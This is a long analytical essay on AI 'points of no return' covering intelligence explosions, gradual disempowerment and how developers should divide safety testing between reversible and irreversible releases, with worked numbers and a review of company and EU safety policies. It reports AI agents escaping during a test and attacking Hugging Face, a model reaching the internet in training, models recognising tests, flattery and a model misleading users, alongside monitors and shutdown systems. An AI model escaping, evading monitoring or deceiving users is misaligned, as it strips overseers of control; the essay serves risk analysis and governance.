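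The disagreement is largely about what counts as similar enough. OpenAI's later models behaved better in tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, but such practice is less like the real thing when a model recognises the test. Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in taking over, and what happens before the first superhuman system is built. If weaker systems try to take over first and fail, people will at least have had a warning.

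### AI systems that build their successors

AI progress could also become too fast for people to correct mistakes. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If better models do more of this work and so produce still better models sooner, the result could be what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

On September 28, 2026, more than 20 researchers urged governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who all wrote in a personal capacity. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their paper. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Years of progress might then take months or less. The researchers fear that AI systems could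 irreversibly escape human control, or that one company or country could turn a small lead into a decisive one. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they cite tentative estimates that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

If three years of AI progress took three months, more than two years' worth of progress at the old pace would fit into 69 days, the time that passed before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents.

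There is good evidence that AI research is being automated. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. It's much less clear that this has sped up progress. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up.

These findings are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed, and 90 percent to multiply it by ten. Going from 90 to 95 percent would double the speed again. Most of the acceleration could therefore come when AI does nearly all the work, which is a reason not to take too much comfort from Anthropic's result.

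Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more chips or staff. Suppose AI algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. This changes the size of later improvements directly, by s percent, because researchers can build on the gain but have also used up some of the easier ideas. It also makes models c percent more capable, and each 1 percent of extra capability increases later improvements by r percent. Progress keeps accelerating if:

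s + c × r > 1

If s is 0.4, c is 0.5 and r is 0.8 (invented numbers), the sum is 0.8 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 15 percent longer than the last. If r rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and each doubling takes about 7 percent less time. If the first doubling took a year, the tenth would take six and a half months, so governments would have years to react. They would have much less time if the sum were further above 1. With a sum of 2, and a first doubling that again took a year, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and efficiency would in theory become infinite within two years.

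According to Cunningham and colleagues, a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been roughly 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point multiplies productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 for a 15 percent gain. Their estimate is rough and the gain has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

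AI progress could also be held back because researchers need chips to run experiments, and AI may still lack the judgement to choose which ones are worth running. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the September paper also accepts that limits on hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can shoot towards infinity only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI quickly falls towards zero. If training and testing a model always took three months, there could be only four generations a year, however clever the researchers were.

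IFP, an American think tank, reached a similar view in 2026. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but thought people understood much less about how much this would speed up AI development. On this evidence, society hasn't yet passed a point of no return of this kind, though it may be getting closer.

Crossing Cunningham's threshold would make AI progress harder to stop. While progress depends on more chips, a government can slow it by limiting their supply. Once progress can sustain itself without more chips, someone has to stop the research that companies run on chips they already have.

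### A loss of influence that nobody notices

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without an intelligence explosion or any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to pay taxes, work and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this need protects us, because we have never had to live without it.

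Society's need for human labor gives people ways to reverse decisions they dislike. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but refusing achieves little if AI does the work instead. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) compares the future it warns about with states that live on oil revenue. Such states depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

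Attempts to fix one part of this problem may worsen another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for money, and it would no longer need their taxes. A country that limited AI to avoid this might fall behind one that didn't.

People could become richer throughout this process, so it might not look like a catastrophe until they tried to change something and couldn't. The case for expecting this is mostly theoretical. Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers have received around 60 percent of national income for more than a century, despite extensive automation. They argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complicated ones, whereas AI may compete with people at almost all mental work. That is plausible, but the figures they cite don't show it happening yet.

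*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock brings it down. For example, years of AI-written fraud might leave people unwilling to trust official messages, while power companies come to rely on software that few engineers understand. A cyberattack that the country would once have survived could then cause lasting collapse. In Kulveit's version, society may not collapse, and the economy may even thrive.

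Kasirzadeh compares accumulative existential risk from AI to a frog in slowly heating water. She does not say where the critical threshold lies, but suggests that setting one would require risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and regular monitoring.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a country hands its public services over to AI in ten steps. Each step raises the cost of going back by 20 percent, because experienced staff leave, training courses close and other services come to rely on the change. (Users' attachment to GPT-4o was a small obstacle of this kind.) After ten steps, going back costs about 6.2 times as much as at the start (1.2^10). The tenth step alone adds slightly more than the original cost.

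Turning back costs 2.99 times the original cost after six steps and 3.58 times after seven. If the country is willing to pay up to three times the original cost, it can still turn back after the sixth step but not after the seventh. The seventh step may look no different from the sixth, and the officials who approve it may not realize that it matters more.

Control is easiest while the harms are still unclear, which makes this problem worse. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma, from his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, which uses lead in petrol as one example. Banning leaded petrol would have been cheap in the early 1920s, before car makers had designed engines around it, but good evidence of how much it harmed the public came decades later.

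We can add the dilemma to the example of public services by supposing that each step has a 10 percent chance of revealing a serious harm. People then have only a 47 percent chance of discovering the harm within six steps, while they are still willing to pay to turn back. If better monitoring raised the chance at each step to 20 percent, they would have a 74 percent chance of discovering it in time. Making each step easier to reverse would also help. If each step raised the cost of going back by 10 percent instead of 20, the country could take eleven steps before it was too late, and would have a 69 percent chance of discovering the harm in time even without better monitoring.

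### Reasons to doubt that such points exist

Whether society has passed a point of no return depends on who is trying to turn back and what they can do. For example, AI safety researchers might lose all influence over AI companies while a government could still switch off the data centres. Anyone who claims that it is too late should therefore say which people and measures they have in mind. Kokotajlo accepts that influence may fade over several years, in which case the point of no return has no exact date.

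People have also been too pessimistic about controlling technologies. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled the ones it built. Leaded petrol looked entrenched, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

Controls on uranium and the phase-out of leaded petrol are not very reassuring precedents for AI. Inspectors can track uranium much more easily than copies of an AI model file. Getting rid of leaded petrol took most of a century and did nothing for the people lead had already harmed.

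Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit consider only feedback that makes the danger worse. They describe a society sliding towards disaster without much opposition, although people usually organise against changes that threaten them. Events could branch or reverse as a result. (Real frogs, for that matter, jump out when the water gets too warm.)

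Adaptation can greatly reduce the costs calculated earlier. Suppose each step still raises the cost of going back by 20 percent, but people then find ways to cut it by 10 percent, perhaps by keeping some trained staff in reserve. After ten steps, going back costs 2.2 times as much as at the start, compared with 6.2 times without adaptation.

However, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could also weaken opposition. A government with advanced surveillance might predict protests and stop them before they grew. Both sides could be right at different times, so a lot depends on whether people object early enough for their objections to count. Governments and companies can still reverse some decisions about AI, as the Fable 5 order and OpenAI's training pauses show, but each case involved only one company.

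Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before anyone builds it, and he doesn't claim that opposition would make the future safe. The September paper similarly warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke a war. Such a war could also be a point of no return, even if the AI that both sides feared would never have worked.

Beliefs about points of no return can also be self-fulfilling. Jedlička uses the example of a healthy bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. If enough people wrongly decided that it was too late to control AI, they might stop trying and so make it too late.

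### Signs that a point is near or past

The table suggests what to look for in each case. None of these signs would be conclusive alone.

| Danger | Signs that a point is near | Signs that it may be past |
|---|---|---|
| A system that people can't control | Models try to escape or disable monitoring, and safeguards that worked on one model fail on the next | Copies keep running on machines that nobody can find or shut down |
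| Self-improving AI | Each point on the Epoch index makes research at least 15 percent more productive, and progress accelerates without more chips or staff | People can't follow the research or stop it, even when governments and companies agree to |
| Gradual disempowerment | Workers' share of income falls for years, AI makes more major decisions, and taxes on people's work bring in less of the state's revenue | Voters, courts and strikers repeatedly try to reverse a use of AI and fail |

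Signs that a point of no return is near are more useful than signs that it has been passed, which mostly come too late to help. A single failed attempt to turn back is weak evidence that the point has been passed, because a better-organised attempt might succeed.

AI companies hold most of the information about self-improvement. The September paper therefore proposes placing auditors inside the companies and requiring the companies to report how much research they have automated, how fast AI is improving and how they use AI in high-stakes decisions. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide spending among staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With these figures, outsiders could check whether 9 percent is still about right.

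Gradual disempowerment is harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI, how much of what is widely read is still written by people, and how complicated laws have become. But they list where any tipping points are as an open research question. Workers' share of income could also fall for reasons other than AI, such as weaker unions.

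A more direct approach would be to practise working without AI. A hospital could do without its AI systems for one day a year and record the cost, how long the changeover took and which tasks nobody remembered how to do. If the cost rose by 20 percent a year, it would be about 2.5 times as high after five years. Managers could see the increase while they still had staff who knew the old methods.

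## Whether safety effort should concentrate on irreversible steps

Few people can test a dangerous model, secure its weights or investigate what it did, so an AI company that examines one step of development more closely will examine another less closely. One proposal is to put most of this effort into the steps that nobody can undo. The obvious ones are publishing a model's weights, having them stolen, and letting a model act on outside systems where it could do permanent damage.

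### The case for concentration

A mistake usually does less harm when the company can undo the step that led to it, and the company can still learn from it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. More testing beforehand might not have caught these problems, because nobody knew to look for them.

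Before an open release, testers have to find in advance what the developer of a hosted model can partly learn from use.

Irreversible steps are rarer than reversible ones. OpenAI updates its hosted models often, but gpt-oss in 2025 was its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours a year for safety work on 20 releases, one of them open-weight. Equal shares would give each release 50 hours. If the team spends 500 hours on the open-weight release, the other 19 still get about 26 hours each.

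The extra hours matter most for rare faults. Suppose a tester can check 60 conversations an hour, and the model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000. The team has a 26 percent chance of seeing the fault in 50 hours of testing and a 95 percent chance in 500. Taking the extra hours from hosted releases lowers the chance for each of those releases from 26 percent to about 15 percent, but the developer can still withdraw a hosted model when users find the fault.

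### A simple measure of the loss

A short formula shows when this argument works:

expected loss = p × [r × (time to detect + time to withdraw) + R]

Here p is the chance that a step contains a serious fault, r is the harm the fault does each day, and R is the residual harm. The numbers below are invented, and one unit of harm could stand for $1 million.

Let p be 0.05 and r be 1. Suppose a developer needs four days to notice a fault in its hosted model and one day to withdraw it, close to what happened with GPT-4o. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so assume they cause harm for 365 days, until defences catch up.

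| Residual harm (R) | Hosted release (5 days) | Open release (365 days) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 18.35 | 52 to 1 |
| 500 | 25.25 | 43.25 | 1.7 to 1 |

When R is 2, nearly all the harm from an open release builds up day by day, as it might if criminals used the model to write fraudulent emails. Being able to withdraw the model prevents most of that harm. When R is 500, most of the harm happens at once and nobody can repair it, as when someone uses the model to release a pathogen. Withdrawing the model five days later prevents little of the harm. The ratio falls to 10 to 1 when R is 35, and to 2 to 1 when R is 355.

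Concentrating safety effort on irreversible steps is much more useful when harm builds slowly than when it is immediate. If a model could cause an immediate disaster, the developer has to prevent that before anyone uses the model, whether the plan is to host the model or publish it.

Slow detection also makes a hosted release more like an open one. If the developer took 200 days to notice the fault instead of four, the loss from the hosted release with R at 2 would rise from 0.35 to 10.15, more than half the loss from the open release.

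The example gives both releases the same p and r, which probably understates the risk of open release, because other people can remove a published model's safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. The formula is more useful for seeing which quantities matter than for deciding whether a particular model is safe.

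### Where the next hour does most good

The next hour of testing should go wherever it prevents the most loss. That depends on how much work testers have already done on each step as well as on the size of the possible loss, so a loss 52 times as large doesn't justify 52 times the effort.

Suppose a developer has one hosted release, one open release and 1,000 hours for testing. Each 100 hours of testing halves a release's chance of containing a fault. If R is 2, the developer should start with the open release. After 571 hours, its expected loss has fallen from 18.35 to 0.35, the same as that of the untested hosted release. An hour of testing now reduces expected loss equally on either release, so the developer should divide the remaining 429 hours evenly. In total, the open release gets 786 hours and the hosted one gets 214.

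With R at 500, the best division is 539 hours and 461. The table shows the total expected loss that remains under three policies.

| Division of 1,000 hours | Loss left if R = 2 | Loss left if R = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the open release | 0.37 | 25.29 |
| Half on each | 0.58 | 2.14 |
| The best division | 0.16 | 2.07 |

When harm builds slowly, putting every hour into the open release is better than dividing the hours equally between it and the hosted model, though keeping some for the hosted model is better still. An equal division is almost as good as the best one when harm is immediate, and neglecting the hosted model is then a serious mistake. The case for concentration is stronger when hours are scarce, and with R at 2 and only 500 hours, the developer should put them all into the open release.

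Testers can also use their hours to speed up fault detection. An alarm that reduced detection time for the hosted model from four days to one would cut its expected loss from 0.35 to 0.20 if R were 2, but only from 25.25 to 25.10 if R were 500.

### Faults that begin before the final check

Many faults begin long before the check meant to catch them. GPT-4o's flattery came from changes to its training. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's training had rewarded some agents for getting around restrictions. A team that waits for the last check can observe only a fault's effects, and a model that recognises a test may not show them.

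A strict final check can stop the release of a dangerous model even if nobody understands why it is dangerous. When OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, it had not yet found out why the model misled users. Staff who know a strict check is coming also have a reason to fix problems earlier.

Some protections for open models, such as filtering the training data, have to start early. A developer should therefore decide before pretraining whether it might publish the weights. If it might, every stage of that model's development deserves extra care. If it will only host the model, it can rely more on monitoring and limits on access.

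Concentrating safety work this way takes more effort than an intensive test in the last week. It still saves effort if the developer expects to publish only a few of its models, but much less if it publishes most of them.

### Withdrawal needs staff and practice

In the example, a hosted model has a low expected loss only because people are watching it and can withdraw it. If a company moved those people to work on its open releases, and finding and withdrawing a faulty hosted model then took 60 days, the expected loss with R at 2 would rise almost ninefold, from 0.35 to 3.10.

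O'Brien and colleagues suggest modelling the team that handles such faults on security operations centres, which are typically staffed at all hours. They also warn that companies may hesitate to withdraw a model because doing so could damage their reputation, finances or legal position. Companies can test the software in a rehearsal, but a decision that would upset real customers is harder to rehearse.

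Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has shown how much preparation can achieve. It built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Control Room is part of the shared system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own off switch.

Detection has become faster too. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the internet in September 2026, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also ran the records of the July attack through its new monitors, which raised an alarm at the point in the records about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

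The replay was an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. The September incident is better evidence, since the monitors caught it live. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, which shows that work can still take a long time to resume after a quick stop.

Much of the work of keeping steps reversible needs to be done only once. A stop system that a company builds this year can protect hundreds of later training runs, leaving most of its testers free to work on irreversible steps. Maintaining the ability to withdraw a model still takes effort, but the company may be able to do that and also examine open releases thoroughly.

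### Steps with the wrong label

Concentrating safety effort on irreversible steps also requires knowing which steps can be undone, and companies can get this wrong. Before its changes in summer 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored its staff's use of its most advanced models and the training runs for those models, which it considered the riskiest kinds of work. It did not monitor every other use of models with tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, which was outside the two areas OpenAI mainly monitored.

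A hosted release can also be mislabelled as reversible, because a competitor may copy some of the model's abilities before the developer withdraws it. Experts, including those at Gladstone AI and METR, disagree about how to label training.

In the example with R at 2, suppose a step that looks like a hosted release has a 10 percent chance of turning out to be as irreversible as an open one. Its expected loss is then 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 18.35, or 2.15, about six times the original figure. The chance that the step is mislabeled accounts for 85 percent of that loss.

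A company can reduce this danger by asking, for every step, what outsiders could keep if the company changed its mind and what the model could reach while running. Answering these questions should take far less time than a full safety test. If either answer is uncertain, the company can treat the step as irreversible or remove the source of the doubt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) takes the second approach, arguing that developers should train their most advanced models without any live internet access.

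The risks from reversible steps can also add up. With the invented numbers, weekly updates to a hosted model would have an expected loss of 18.2 over a year, about the same as one open release. A series of updates could also contribute to the accumulative risk Kasirzadeh describes, even if no single update deserved much attention.

A company could deal with this by comparing its current model with the one it offered a year ago as well as last week's version. It would also have to consider different dangers together. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks usually judge one risk at a time and often don't explain how to combine the results.

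### What caution costs

Thorough tests take time, so a company that runs them can lose its lead, and any benefits of the model can be delayed. OpenAI says that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

Delaying a release is much harder for a company that is behind its competitors than for one that is ahead. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the blogger thezvi argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic had a clear enough lead to wait too. He suggested that it release no new top model until the end of 2026 unless OpenAI upgraded its own or somebody else caught up.

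Concentrating safety effort on irreversible steps can reduce how much caution delays a model's benefits. A developer can host a model while deciding whether to publish its weights, so the public gets most of the benefits right away and waits only for those that depend on having the weights.

Suppose publishing the weights brings 0.2 more units of benefit a day than hosting, and extra tests would delay publication by 60 days. The delay loses 12 units of benefit. With R at 2, each percentage point by which the tests reduce the chance of a fault saves 3.67 units, so the tests are worth the delay only if they reduce that chance from 5 percent to 1.7 percent or less. A developer that has already tested its model well might reasonably decide to publish without them.

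Common standards would put a careful company at less of a disadvantage. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed level of ability. They did not say how anyone would enforce this. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such agreements help only if they include the companies most likely to publish dangerous model weights.

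### Where existing rules put their checks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that companies' policies share, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests, which may take place during training, before deployment and afterwards. The policies therefore rely on more than one check, but they differ in which steps and dangers they treat most strictly.

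OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may release such a model only once it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has defined those safeguards. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level.

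OpenAI also considers reversibility when deciding which dangers to track under the framework. It tracks an ability only if the ability could lead to severe harm that is "instantaneous or irremediable" and meets four other conditions. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of the tracked dangers have a very high R, so the measure above favours careful checks before any kind of release. Slow harms, for which publishing weights makes the greatest difference, mostly fall outside the framework, though OpenAI deals with some of them under other policies.

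OpenAI may have to assess a model again before publishing its weights, and its framework suggests that testers fine-tune the model first, as an attacker might. But the thresholds for dangerous ability are the same whether a model is hosted or openly released. OpenAI must have strong security against theft while it is developing a model that reaches the High capability threshold, whereas most safeguards against malicious users can wait until release.

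One clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, so an irreversible step by one company can weaken protections at another. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

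*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, objects that the framework doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Without that standard, a requirement for "sufficient" safeguards may be easy to meet. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August and introducing safeguards earlier in development.

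In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that before developers start or continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models, they should have to document why it is safe, ideally in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

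*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed procedure. A second member of staff would write a report on possible flaws in the argument. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody answered an urgent alarm in time. If staff found a flaw that undermined the case, such as a new security weakness, they would follow a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

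The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. They therefore set no standard for publishing weights. A safety case for an open release would also be harder to write, because the developer can't know in what context people will use the model. Ziosi and colleagues add that safety cases suit mature technologies and can't rule out unknown dangers, so a well-written case might make people overconfident.

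Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties precautions to a model's abilities. Version 3.0 weakens the promise to pause and relies on published risk reports and plans for improving safety. The policy treats theft of model weights as a separate problem that needs its own security measures. Open release hardly comes up because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Developers that sign it have to set limits on acceptable risk, leave a safety margin, and explain in a report why they went ahead with a release. If the risk remains unacceptable, they should add protections, halt deployment or recall the model. Ziosi and colleagues say the margin should allow for weak tests, later improvements in a model's abilities, and people getting around its safeguards. All three are reasons to leave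 a wider margin for an open release, because the developer can't correct the model afterwards.

Özcan and colleagues explain that the Code advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Because developers can't easily monitor a published model, the Code encourages them to put more effort into safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users. A separate commitment covers protection against theft and lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. A developer doesn't have to protect a model this way if a more capable one is already public, so here too one company's open release can reduce the precautions others must take.

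| Rule | Main check | Open release | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Before release at High, during development at Critical | May need a new assessment, but with the same thresholds | Strong security during development from High upward |
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | Before starting or continuing reinforcement learning | Outside their scope | Not the main aim, which is to keep agents contained |
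| Anthropic's policy, Version 3.0 | Depends on the model's abilities | Hardly arises | Separate security measures |
| EU Code of Practice | Before release, with follow-up afterwards | More emphasis on work before release | A separate commitment |

These rules address theft more distinctly than open release. This may be because companies have a commercial reason to protect their weights, while a strict rule on publishing weights would restrict some companies that want to release them.

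The rules are weakest on models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with European and Californian rules, covers publicly released models. It covers internal models only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight. Under this framework, a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack might have received less scrutiny than an ordinary update to ChatGPT.

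### Other ways to divide the effort

A company could instead check every stage. OpenAI's policy, published in November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software.

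Using several checks gives the company more than one chance to catch the same fault. If three checks each miss 10 percent of faults, and their misses are independent, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if 2 percent of faults can fool every check, perhaps because the model recognises when it is being tested, about 21 in 1,000 get through. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends testing protections both separately and together, which could reveal some of these shared weaknesses.

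Another option is to put most of the effort into early checks. METR argues that testing just before release suits products such as cars, where most of the danger is to the customer. Researchers who work with dangerous pathogens have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results, and METR thinks the same should apply to developers of powerful AI.

Early checks can prevent a mistake from reaching later stages, but developers know less then. For instance, filtering training data requires them to predict which material is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may still combine harmless facts into dangerous knowledge. The Forum reports that developers currently rely more on later protections because they can apply and assess those more reliably.

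OpenAI's proposal for shared limits has a similar measurement problem. The company wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. However, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

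Finally, companies can spend money on making irreversible steps easier to undo. With R at 2, hosting a model instead of publishing it reduces the expected loss from 18.35 to 0.35. To get the same reduction from an open release, testers would have to remove 98 percent of its faults. With R at 500, hosting removes only 42 percent of the loss, so it is a much weaker substitute for testing.

Hosting first and publishing later can provide part of this benefit. Suppose a hosted trial exposes four out of five serious faults, and the developer publishes the weights only if the trial exposes none. With R at 2, the expected loss falls from 18.35 to about 4. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the faults the trial misses. The trial therefore has to last long enough, and let users change the model enough, to reveal the faults that would matter after publication.

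Companies can also make training more reversible. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's guidelines would have developers record everything they use a model for, such as writing training data or grading other models' answers. If the model later turned out to be faulty, they could find what it had affected and remove that influence. Without such records, a developer might delete the faulty model and unknowingly keep training its successors on data it wrote.
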